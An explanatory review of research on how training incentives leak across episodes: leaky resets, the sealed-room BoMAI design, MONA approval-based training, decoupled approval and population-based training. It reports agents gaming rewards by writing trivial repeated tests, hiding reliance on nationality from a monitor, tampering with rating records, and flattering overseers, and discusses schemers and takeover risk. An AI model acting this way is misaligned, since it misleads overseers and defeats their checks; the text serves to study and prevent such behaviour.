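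But a reset doesn't deter an agent from creating conditions that increase its reward before the episode ends. If an agent blocks a camera at step 5 and collects extra reward at step 20, resetting the camera when the episode ends at step 50 doesn't remove the incentive to block it.

Every reset must preserve the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or the model couldn't learn. The weights are therefore not part of $S_{k+1}$, but they carry effects of one episode into the next. Usually this is just learning, but Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes "schemers", AIs that understand their training and perform well in it specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Such a system might behave well in one episode to influence how training changes it. Restoring the environment doesn't remove this motive, because the system isn't aiming for a higher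 score in the next episode.

### Full and leaky resets in the game

Suppose a fair coin, rather than the learner's previous move, sets the state before each round of the game. A learner that defects gets 1/2 or −1/2, which averages 0. One that cooperates gets 0 or −1, which averages −1/2. Cooperating still lowers the current round's reward by 1/2, but it no longer raises later rewards.

This holds over any horizon, so even a far-sighted learner with $\gamma = 0.99$ should defect. An outer loop would favour defection too. If it compared one cooperator with one defector after a single round, the defector would have the higher reward three times out of four. The cooperator would win only when its own coin lands well and the defector's lands badly.

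Real resets may miss something. Suppose the previous move carries over as the state with probability $L$, and a fair coin sets the state otherwise. Cooperating now makes the favourable state more likely next round by exactly $L$, and that state is worth 1 more than the other. So cooperation adds $L$ to the expected next reward and costs 1/2 now. A learner that cooperates with probability $p$ averages

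$$p\left(L - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \tfrac{L}{2}$$

per round in the long run. With $L = 1$ this gives $(p-1)/2$, as in the original game, and with $L = 0$ it gives $-p/2$.

| Chance that the state carries over, $L$ | Average when always defecting | Average when always cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

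Cooperation earns more reward in the long run only when $L$ is above 1/2. Smaller leaks can matter in other settings, because the threshold is this high only when the reward gained is just twice the reward given up, as in this game. If a system gives up $c$ in reward to create a condition that earns it $B$ once in the next episode, creating the condition is worthwhile when $L > c/B$. If $B$ is a hundred times $c$, a reset that fails more than 1% of the time is enough. If the system gives up nothing to create the condition, any leak is enough.

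Conditions that last are also more worthwhile. Suppose a condition survives each reset with probability $L$ and pays $b$ in every episode until a reset removes it. Its expected total payoff is

$$b\,(L + L^2 + L^3 + \dots) = \frac{bL}{1-L},$$

which is more than the cost when $L > c/(b+c)$. This is the same threshold as the one for $\gamma$ when a condition pays $b$ at every later step. A leaky reset therefore works like a discount factor between episodes.

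An average value of $L$ can be misleading. If a reset restores 999 files out of 1,000 but always misses the same one, then $L = 1$ for anything the system writes to that file, and training that rewards later success will favour behaviour that uses it. Designers therefore need to know $L$ for the leakiest part of the state that could affect the score, which is much harder to establish than an average.

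If some leak is unavoidable, myopic training can still hide the incentive it creates from the learner. Designers could also rotate learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner inherits changes made by another.

### The boxed episodic agent

The fullest formal proposal built on an episode boundary comes from Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They worried that a very capable reinforcement learner could take over the world and give itself maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime. Their alternative, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), maximises only the reward for its current episode. It plans ahead to the end of the episode, so it is less myopic than an agent with $\gamma = 0$, which considers only its immediate reward.

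BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. While the door is closed, no information can leave. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens, filling any remaining steps with a reward of 0 and an empty message. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. A time limit prevents an episode from lasting forever.

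BoMAI chooses its actions only to get reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has already received all of that reward. So it gains nothing by affecting the outside world in any particular way.

BoMAI's design stops credit at the end of an episode but resets very little. The agent's beliefs draw on its entire history, and the outside world continues from the state the operator left it in. BoMAI's output today can change what the operator does tonight, and therefore the state of the room tomorrow. The independence condition therefore fails, and an incentive to improve later episodes remains. BoMAI's planning ignores this incentive because its objective covers only the current episode, but an outer loop that compared many such agents over many episodes might well reveal it.

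### What Cohen and colleagues prove

The room makes outside influence useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI's model of the world also has to reflect this. The operator's rewards are stored in computer memory, which someone could alter. An advanced agent might therefore hypothesize that its reward is whatever the memory contains, and that it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis predicts the agent's past rewards just as well as the harmless hypothesis that its reward is whatever the operator enters. Cohen and colleagues warn that "nice" properties of a causal influence diagram therefore don't by themselves guarantee that the agent behaves nicely.

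They deal with the problem through BoMAI's prior, the weight it gives each model of the world before seeing any evidence. Each model has only $\ell$ cells of working memory during an episode, but unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Tracking the outside world during an episode takes extra cells, so a small $\beta$ favours models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) refined this by also counting a model's internal computation states, because doubling their number is equivalent to adding a memory cell.

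The safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that the episode's actions caused. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to seek power outside the room.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually becomes at least as useful as a human mentor, measured by expected reward per episode. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and this is more likely the more BoMAI expects to learn from it. They prove that the probability of calling on the mentor falls to zero. They suspect that BoMAI's reward would far exceed the mentor's, but they don't prove this.

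### The assumptions, and which one deployment breaks

The proofs assume that BoMAI starts by assigning some probability to the true model of the world and to the mentor's true policy. To guarantee this, BoMAI must consider an enormous range of models, including one that simulates the entire world, so nobody could run it. Cohen and colleagues offer it as a theoretical design whose features might carry over to practical systems.

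The safety theorem also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simple control tasks on a public leaderboard and took, for each, the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Tasks with more variables tended to need wider networks, ranging from 8 units to 1,600. But two tasks with 24 variables each had networks of 400 and 1,600 units, so the number of variables is at best a rough guide to network width. The tasks were also separate from one another, whereas the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the room. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

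They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the room is opaque. Their design puts the operator in a glass box surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with a Faraday cage to block radio signals. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, including the operator. They argue that this would limit the information that gets out during an episode to any chosen number of bits, given some physical assumptions, for example that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with only their body and clothes. They think a nation or a large company could afford it.

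Finally, the theorem describes what happens eventually but doesn't specify when. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that BoMAI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

Ordinary deployments break the sealed-room assumption. An assistant that sends emails, edits files or runs code on other machines affects the outside world during its episode, and those effects can influence the rewards it has yet to receive in that episode. For example, a coding agent that works on a task for a week can alter the test server on Monday and pass its tests on Friday as a result. Practical systems also violate the assumption about the true model of the world, but that only means the proof doesn't apply to them, whereas without the sealed room the agent can gain by changing the outside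 world.

The room doesn't protect the operator from BoMAI either. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether they are. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer after the episode and, in the next one, ask BoMAI for the best argument against its new proposal. They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. But they argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

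The sealed room also limits how the operator can grade. If BoMAI proposes a cancer treatment, the operator has to judge the proposal by reading it. They can't try the treatment on patients before giving the reward, because the episode ends before the door opens.

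## Training on an overseer's approval

In approval-based training, the overseer grades every action before knowing how it turns out, as BoMAI's operator does with a proposal. The overseer does this even when they could wait to see the outcome.

Approval also solves a practical problem, which is that myopic training often produces useless agents. The delivery robot loses 0.3 for calling the lift and between 0.2 and 1 for going upstairs, and it earns its reward of 5 only when it delivers the parcel. With $\gamma = 0$ and no overseer, it stays downstairs, because every useful move reduces its immediate reward and the reward for delivery comes at a later step.

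In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that a person could supply the missing foresight. His "approval-directed" agent takes the action it expects its overseer to rate highest. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an online version of the proposal, starts from the worry that if machines as smart as people pursue their own objectives, those objectives may shape the future as much as ours do. An approval-directed agent can act sensibly without a long-term objective of its own. It might book a flight months in advance because it expects the overseer to approve, and it needn't care whether anyone takes the trip.

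### Foresight from the overseer

MONA turns this idea into a training method. In state $s$, the agent learns to choose the action

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The formula contains no sum over later steps.

Suppose the robot's overseer knows that the lift saves 0.8 compared with the stairs. The overseer adds 0.8 to the score for calling the lift, so calling it scores 0.5 in total, while doing nothing scores 0. When the robot reaches the lift, the overseer expects a delivery worth 5 and approves of going up. The robot now delivers parcels, although training never credits one step with the reward from another step.

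In their online post announcing MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward", because whoever sets the reward has already thought about the future. They contrast it with "foresight-via-optimization", where the training algorithm passes later rewards back to earlier actions. They consider foresight-via-reward easier to control because the agent's strategies have to make sense to a person. The person needn't have thought of them first, since an agent could come up with a new plan and explain why it would work.

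The overseer can spend thousands of hours researching an estimate, ask another language model, or have the agent justify its action, but the estimate must not depend on what the action led to. If the lift is out of order, the robot still earns approval for calling it, and will keep calling it until the overseer's estimate changes. But the same rule prevents the robot from raising the approval for an action by manipulating what happens afterwards.

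### Test-driven Development

The coding model that writes its own tests comes from Test-driven Development, an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. The experiment imitates tasks that developers can't fully check themselves, so they have to rely on the agent for part of the evaluation. The agent, a 2024 Google language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program based on the problem and the tests.

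Google had already trained the model heavily on problems like these, which left little room for improvement. Farquhar and colleagues therefore told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. These instructions lowered its starting performance, but they believe the instructions also subtly affected what the model tried during training.

They had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty good tests that the agent never saw. The rewards worked as follows:

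- For the tests, a separate, unchanging copy of Gemini gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The average score, along with minor terms for the format and number of tests, counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the program.
- For the program, the agent received the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

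The grader's instructions didn't include coverage, which is how much of the problem the tests check. Ten copies of one trivial test could therefore satisfy the instructions if the expected answer was right.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, each from a different random seed. Both groups received the same rewards, but ordinary training credited the tests with their own rating plus the later reward for the program, while MONA credited them only with the rating. Rating each step is therefore not a safeguard by itself, because the ordinary agents received those ratings too.

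After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent made fewer obvious mistakes, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. An ordinary agent's tests covered only single words and an empty string. A MONA agent's tests also covered whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

By about 500 steps, the ordinary agents were hacking the reward. For a problem about sorting a list, one of them wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed every test. Leaving out the sorting command also made the program eight characters shorter, which raised the reward by 0.016. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same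 answer.

The ordinary agents ended with higher measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on the held-out tests. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA agents get less measured reward more or less by definition, because MONA doesn't maximise total reward. The agents had no control over the held-out tests, so they could score well on them only by writing better programs. The ordinary agents got their extra reward by making the condition for reward easier to meet.

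### Why the myopic agents wrote good tests

Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, so a failure to discover it doesn't explain why the MONA agents avoided it. But removing the reward for easy tests doesn't create a reward for thorough ones. Daniel Filan raised this in a 2025 podcast interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA. If the grader scores tests only on correctness, trivial tests earn full marks under MONA too, and they are the shortest and simplest to write.

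Lindner thought that such a grader still wouldn't lead to the hack, because the model doesn't start out writing trivial tests and nothing in the training would push it towards them. He agreed that a reward for simplicity could change this. He also suspected that the actual grader slightly favoured broader tests, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team never ran the experiment with a reward for correctness alone, so we don't know how much of the good result came from any such preference.

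Lindner considered such a grader realistic, since a human overseer would also find it odd to see the same test ten times, even without recognising the hack. This suggests that the overseer must rate the normal action at least slightly above the one that sets up the hack, but doesn't need to detect the hack itself. If the overseer rates both actions the same, the agent's choice depends on its habits, and it could still create easy conditions for itself incidentally.

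The agents sometimes cheated within the second step as well, by writing the expected answers into the program, but the penalty for each character exceeded the reward these programs earned.

### Loan Applications

In a second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned it. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

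The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did much better than that without alerting the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these agents' performance collapsed, so their decisions must have depended on nationality. The MONA agents reached roughly 0.4 and did equally well after the change.

In this experiment, the self-created condition is the summary, which ordinary training reinforces because it makes the later decision easier to get right. The penalty doesn't explain the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

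The approval gave the MONA agents little guidance because it covered only whether the summary mentioned nationality. Filan asked why the agents wrote informative summaries when nobody rewarded them for doing so. Lindner answered that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so an agent could repeat everything relevant. A long application with a short summary would probably have required a better overseer. He also thought that a summary might still reveal nationality by accident, and that stronger training on the second step might teach an agent to use that information.

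These experiments show what MONA does when an agent can find a hack, and the researchers had to work to create such cases. In early versions of Test-driven Development, the model seldom tried any hack, and ordinary training and MONA both produced honest agents. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this for a while but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

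### Approval that depends on outcomes

Approval can also be based on measuring how useful an action is instead of guessing. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with Loan Applications. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model read it and made the decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still learned myopically, one step at a time.

Multi-step reward hacking returned, as the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality. Changing the nationality on the applications again hurt the agent's results. Although training no longer rewarded the agent for coordinating with its own later steps, it now rewarded coordinating with the frozen model in the same way.

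In the causal diagrams from Theorem 3.1, MONA is safe because no path runs from later states to anything in the objective. The frozen model adds such a path, from the summary through the decision to the approval. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 doesn't remove this path, because the immediate reward now includes the later one. The same thing could easily happen in Test-driven Development. If a frozen model wrote the program and the program's marks became the approval for the tests, easier tests would earn more approval.

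The researchers also used frozen models to check whether the original hack took two steps. They gave the ordinary agents' summaries to a frozen model and compared its decisions with the agents' own. Early in training, the frozen model benefited from the summaries almost as much as the agents did, so the hack needed little coordination. Later the agents benefited much more, which suggests that they had learned to coordinate how they wrote and read the summaries.

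### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the approval term, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. We can apply each to the case of a programmer who oversees an agent's tests.

1. The programmer predicts how she would finish the task herself, and approves of the tests if they would help her. This is one of the safest options but also the most restrictive, because she has to be able to complete the whole plan.
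2. She predicts how useful the tests will be if the agent carries on, without watching it do so. Judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out, so this allows more strategies. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments with language models used it.
3. She asks a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. A trader might notice that easy tests will lead to high marks and bet accordingly. The programmer then approves of the tests without knowing why the forecast is so good.
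4. She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real, and uses her reward as the approval. This prevents hacks that she is very unlikely to complete. But if the agent gives her ten copies of one test, she may write too simple a program in good faith, and her high marks will then reward the agent for misleading her. The frozen model failed in the same way.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. If the simulator were perfect, the incentives would be similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. A real simulator leaves things out, and the agent at least has no incentive to exploit whatever is missing.
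6. The agent finishes the task for real, and the programmer calculates the approval from the final reward just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. MONA is then the same as ordinary training and has no benefit.

The team became stricter about the third option. Their announcement listed prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval, but a few months later they explained that a person must not simply rate the outcome that a highly accurate predictor forecasts, because this restores the incentive to set up outcomes that look good.

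So a more accurate forecast can make approval less safe. Filan worked out that this happens when the overseer foresees that an action will lead to a high reward later but misses the trick behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve of the action, and one who sees both the reward and the trick will disapprove. For example, an agent might propose setting up a company, and the overseer might correctly predict large profits without seeing that they will come from something shady.

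Lindner agreed that this could happen, particularly with prediction markets, but he couldn't think of many convincing cases in which a person would predict the result so well but the steps leading to it so badly. That may be true when the person imagines each step, but it seems less reassuring when the agent delegates work to another program or organisation, because people often trust these to deliver a result without knowing how.

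### Approval from a learned model

People can't rate millions of actions, so a practical system would probably need a model trained to predict their approval. Heath, an independent researcher, tried this in Camera Dropbox. The original experiments there had used exact approval computed from the right solution. His preprint hasn't been peer reviewed.

Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of agents' behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second. He then trained agents on this approval under various settings. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval.

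This is weak evidence about safety because an agent that can barely push a box into the hole has few chances to cheat. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or the hack. The classifiers might also have been too crude for it to learn anything from them. Most settings had only one run, so chance could explain some of the differences between them.

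Heath's approval also came from a classifier trained on labelled examples of hacking. MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't recognise, which are harder to handle. A more informative test would train the classifier only on people's judgements of which actions seem useful, and would run for as long as the original experiments.

### Decoupled approval

Even if the overseer's judgement is sound, the agent may be able to interfere with how the training system records it. Suppose a coding agent can open the file that stores its ratings and overwrite the latest one with full marks. A myopic agent would learn to do this, because the reward is immediate.

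*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, proposes a way around this. Normally the overseer rates the action the agent takes. With decoupled approval, the training system separately draws a second action from those the agent could have taken, and the overseer rates that one instead. Training then adjusts how likely the agent is to choose the rated action.

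To see why this helps, write $A(q)$ for the rating that action $q$ deserves, $C$ for the number that appears after tampering, and $p$ for the chance that the action the agent takes is a tampering one. The average recorded rating for $q$ is

$$(1-p)\,A(q) + p\,C.$$

The factor $1-p$ and the term $p\,C$ are the same for every $q$, so the ratings keep their order unless the agent always tampers. Suppose honest work deserves 0.8, tampering deserves 0, and a tampered record always shows 1. If the agent tampers a tenth of the time, the ratings are:

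| Action | Deserved rating | Recorded when the overseer rates the action taken | Average recorded with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Tampering | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

This agent learns to tamper under ordinary approval and to work honestly under decoupled approval. As $p$ rises, the gap between the two actions shrinks but doesn't reverse. Decoupled approval also doesn't require anyone to recognise the tampering, whereas one of the methods that Uesato and colleagues used for comparison penalised agents through a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering.

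The calculation assumes that a tampered record shows the same number whichever action the overseer was rating. If the agent could alter the record so that only tampering received the highest rating, decoupling would fail. Decoupling also doesn't help when the rated action is itself misleading, because a persuasive but false report will impress the overseer even if the agent never sends it.

Decoupled approval and MONA therefore address different problems. Decoupling protects the record of a rating from the action taken at that moment, while MONA stops an agent from gaining now by setting up later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar to MONA but say it makes stronger assumptions.

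### Flattering the overseer

A MONA agent gains from a high rating, so it has an incentive to make each action look as good as possible. A commenter on the announcement asked whether training would produce actions that look good to the judges but accomplish nothing in the real world.

One of the team replied that this depends on the kind of mistake, and gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but would then see the menu page, approve of going back, and be unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. The agent would waste some clicks but still book the table. The team member also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action in such tasks, which should prevent many silly errors without revealing how the whole task turned out.

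This reply applies to a fairly weak agent whose overseer makes honest mistakes, not to one that has learned which arguments its overseer finds convincing. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which covers Christiano's proposals, considers the stronger worry that an agent would merely appear to do what its operator wants. It suggests training the agent to explain its actions in as much detail as anyone asks for, thoroughly examining a random selection of the explanations, and punishing the agent severely if any of them seems subversive.

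Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to argue for its action before the overseer rates it, but they warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely. The audits would have to catch bad arguments faster than training produces convincing ones, and MONA doesn't help with that. If the overseer's standards shift over many ratings, flattery in one episode can also lead to higher ratings in the next.

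The case for MONA is therefore that flattery within one step is easier to deal with than a hack spread over many. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single action offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation, and that designers can keep each step small enough to limit the damage. An agent that takes many steps can also move into situations that no person has experienced, where overseers have little idea what good behaviour looks like. The argument seems right for small steps, but it depends on the overseer judging them well.

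### How much performance it costs

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that learns only from approval can do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action is the total reward an expert would go on to collect if they took over afterwards. The agent then compares every possible action, assuming the expert will take over afterwards. These actions include the one the expert would choose, so the agent's choice is at least as good. An agent that does this at every step earns at least as much expected reward as the expert, and may earn more.

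For example, the robot's expert might take a lift that is waiting but never call one. The expert's later costs are 0.8 lower if the lift is there, and calling it adds a cost of 0.3, so the agent learns to call it and lowers the total cost by 0.5. An agent that only imitated the expert would keep taking the stairs.

Lindner made the same point to Filan less formally. He can often tell that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he wouldn't have come up with it himself. He expects an agent trained on such judgements to become much better at research than he is, and better still if stronger researchers oversee it. But he doesn't claim that it would match the best agent that could be trained on outcomes with a well-specified reward.

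Filan thought that a system trained on approval might even find AlphaGo's Move 37. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he came back to the board, and the commentators found it unusual but didn't dismiss it. Lindner agreed that a team of experts debating the move might have approved it. To measure how much performance approval training gives up, Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur and seeing how far it surpasses that amateur. This would be more informative than the Test-driven Development experiment, where the reward was so flawed that optimising it less produced better programs.

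MONA saves some computation because it doesn't pass rewards back through time, but Lindner expected that collecting good approval ratings would probably take more resources than this saved. However, his team found that MONA agents sometimes learned good first steps sooner, which made the rest of their training more efficient.

### When to use it

Lindner thinks the usual training of chatbots on human ratings is already close to MONA, because people typically rate one reply at a time. The difference between the two matters more for agents that work on their own. Developers using MONA might stop an agent after an hour and judge whether its approach is sensible, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result.

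The team nevertheless advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. One member said that serious reward hacking was rare at the time, so developers would give up measured performance for little benefit. They recommended first improving monitoring and correcting the reward whenever someone noticed a hack. This advice depends on how much hacking there is and how reliably people notice it, so it could change quickly.

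Monitoring becomes risky when developers also train against it. An agent that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving can learn to stop or to avoid being caught, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewards both. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They would therefore consider MONA earlier for an important safety property if the developers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

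## Selection between models across episodes

Myopic training and approval-based training both limit the credit a model's actions receive during updates. But an outer loop that compares whole models can still favour one that improved its own conditions, even though no update credited it for doing so.

### How population-based training works

Every training run depends on hyperparameters, which are settings that ordinary training does not adjust. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Finding good settings by trial and error can take many runs. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a way to find them during a single run. Population-based training (PBT) trains many models in parallel and repeats four operations:

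1. Step: each model updates its own weights by ordinary training, using its own hyperparameters.
2. Evaluate: the algorithm measures how well each model performs.
3. Exploit: a model that performs badly gives up its weights and hyperparameters and takes over those of a better model.
4. Explore: the algorithm changes the copied hyperparameters slightly at random, and ordinary training resumes.

Ordinary training is the inner loop, while evaluating, copying and changing hyperparameters make up the outer loop.

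The evaluation doesn't have to use the same measure as the updates. Jaderberg and colleagues count this as an advantage, because developers often care about a measure, such as translation quality, that they can't easily train on directly. But the outer loop can therefore also reward something the developers deliberately kept out of the inner loop.

PBT also copies weights, so it spreads behaviour as well as settings. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found that a population could greatly improve performance even without hyperparameter tuning. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of luck, and copying the best performers passes the lucky results on.

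In their tests, Krueger and colleagues applied the outer loop after every $T$ steps of ordinary training, and they call $T$ the interval. The outer loop scored each learner only by its performance on the last step of the interval, then replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.

We can see what this does in the game against one's own previous move. Let $p'$ be the probability that a learner cooperated on the previous step, and $p$ the probability that it cooperates now. Its expected reward now is

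$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2}\,p - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With a discount factor of 0, the inner loop adjusts only $p$, so it pushes every learner towards defection. But the outer loop compares learners that have each played their own policy for a while, so $p'$ and $p$ are about equal. The expected score is then the long-run average, $(p-1)/2$, which rises with $p$.

The same reward favours defection when the algorithm credits it to a single move, and cooperation when the algorithm credits it to a whole model.

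Copying can spread a rare behaviour quickly. If PBT copies each winner once, a single cooperator among 1,000 learners can have 128 descendants after seven rounds. If the cooperators keep ranking at the top, they fill the whole population after twelve. Real selection is slower because a single step is a noisy measure of how a learner usually behaves. The best possible score in the game, 1/2, goes to a learner that happened to cooperate on the second-last step and defect on the last. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical treatment of PBT, includes some of this randomness by making the chance of copying a model proportional to $e^F$, where $F$ is its score. A steady cooperator is then $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely to leave a copy as a steady defector, whose score is 1/2 lower.

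### A wrong guess that pays off in the next round

Krueger and colleagues also built a test for supervised learning, where a model learns to predict given targets and its designers don't intend it to influence them. The model has no inputs. In every round it guesses two numbers, which we can call A and B:

- A comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- B comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, unless the model's last guess for A was above 0.5. In that case B is exactly 0.

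The model's loss is its squared error. Whatever happened in the previous round, the best guess for both numbers is 0.

If the model guesses $g$ for A, its expected squared error on A is $1 + g^2$. A guess just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the error in this round. It also removes the variance of B in the next round, which saves $\sigma^2$. Over many rounds this pays when

$$\sigma^2 > 0.25,$$

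or when $\gamma\sigma^2 > 0.25$ if the learner discounts the next round by $\gamma$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a model that always guesses 0 has an average error of 2 per round, while a model that always guesses slightly more than 0.5 for A has an average error of 1.25. It gets this lower error by making a worse prediction of A and an easier problem out of B.

The inner loop does not reward this. Each update moves the guess for A towards the value that A has just taken, and those values average 0. But the values are random, so the guess fluctuates. If each update moves the guess a fifth of the way to the latest value, it will be above 0.5 about 7% of the time by chance. A population will therefore usually contain some models with guesses above 0.5. If such a model's guess was also above 0.5 one step earlier, the model has no error on B when the outer loop scores it. PBT then tends to copy its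 weights, including the high guess.

### Large populations and short intervals

Krueger and colleagues report that learners without an outer loop passed both tests, almost never pursuing the incentive. Adding PBT did not change the loss, the rewards or the inner loop's discount factor, but learners in large populations then often failed. Their guesses for A rose in the prediction test, and they cooperated in the game.

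For the game, Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners at several intervals. They found most cooperation with large populations and short intervals, and conclude that PBT needs both to produce it. (Some learners cooperated even at an interval of one step, where the outer loop has no longer horizon than the inner one, so learning from correlation must also play a part.)

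They expected population size to matter because larger populations are more likely to contain outliers, and the outer loop preserves and copies outliers that score well. Each learner's policy is a single number $\theta$, initially drawn from a standard normal distribution and converted into a probability of defecting. About 1.4% of learners start out as outliers that cooperate more than 90% of the time. A population of 10 will usually contain none of these, a population of 100 one or two, and a population of 1,000 about fourteen.

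The interval matters because the two loops push in opposite directions. If $q$ is the probability of defecting and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the inner loop raises $\theta$ by an average of $\alpha q(1-q)/2$ per step. Ignoring random fluctuations, a learner that starts by defecting half the time needs about 2,700 steps to reach 90% at a learning rate of 0.01, but only about 27 at a learning rate of 1. Krueger and colleagues drew the starting learning rates from the range between these two values. Twelve rounds of copying take 120 steps at an interval of 10 and 12,000 at an interval of 1,000. With the long interval, even the slowest learners have time to become defectors before a cooperator's descendants can take over.

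PBT may also promote cooperation through learning rates, which it copies along with weights. A cooperator with a low learning rate stays cooperative for longer, so the outer loop may favour agents that learn slowly in the inner loop.

The effect of the interval is surprising compared with ordinary uses of PBT. Doulazmi and colleagues find that frequent selection makes PBT favour short-term gains. For example, lowering the learning rate often improves performance quickly, so frequent selection keeps favouring low learning rates until the whole population is stuck with a mediocre solution. They describe the interval as controlling the optimisation horizon, with longer intervals letting PBT select for longer-term performance.

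The findings are compatible because cooperation in the game is rewarded one step later. An interval of two steps between comparisons is long enough to include that reward, and a longer one gives the inner loop more time to undo the behaviour. If a behaviour lowered reward at first and raised it only after 1,000 steps, an interval of 10 would work against it, since the learner would have to survive about a hundred comparisons in which its score included only the loss.

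It is therefore hard to say how often PBT would have this effect in practice. Doulazmi and colleagues use 32 agents and a conventional interval of a million steps between selections. Krueger's game would probably produce defectors under those conditions. But each investment in the game lowers immediate reward, so the inner loop always trains against it. If creating a condition doesn't lower the learner's immediate reward, the inner loop doesn't train against the behaviour, and even infrequent selection among a few models could spread it.

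### An outer loop that adds up reward

PBT works on a longer timescale than the inner loop, and it also copies whole models. To test whether the longer timescale is enough by itself, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. They were already using REINFORCE as the inner loop, with a discount factor of 0. As the outer loop, it adjusted the learner's parameters to increase the sum of rewards over the last $T$ steps.

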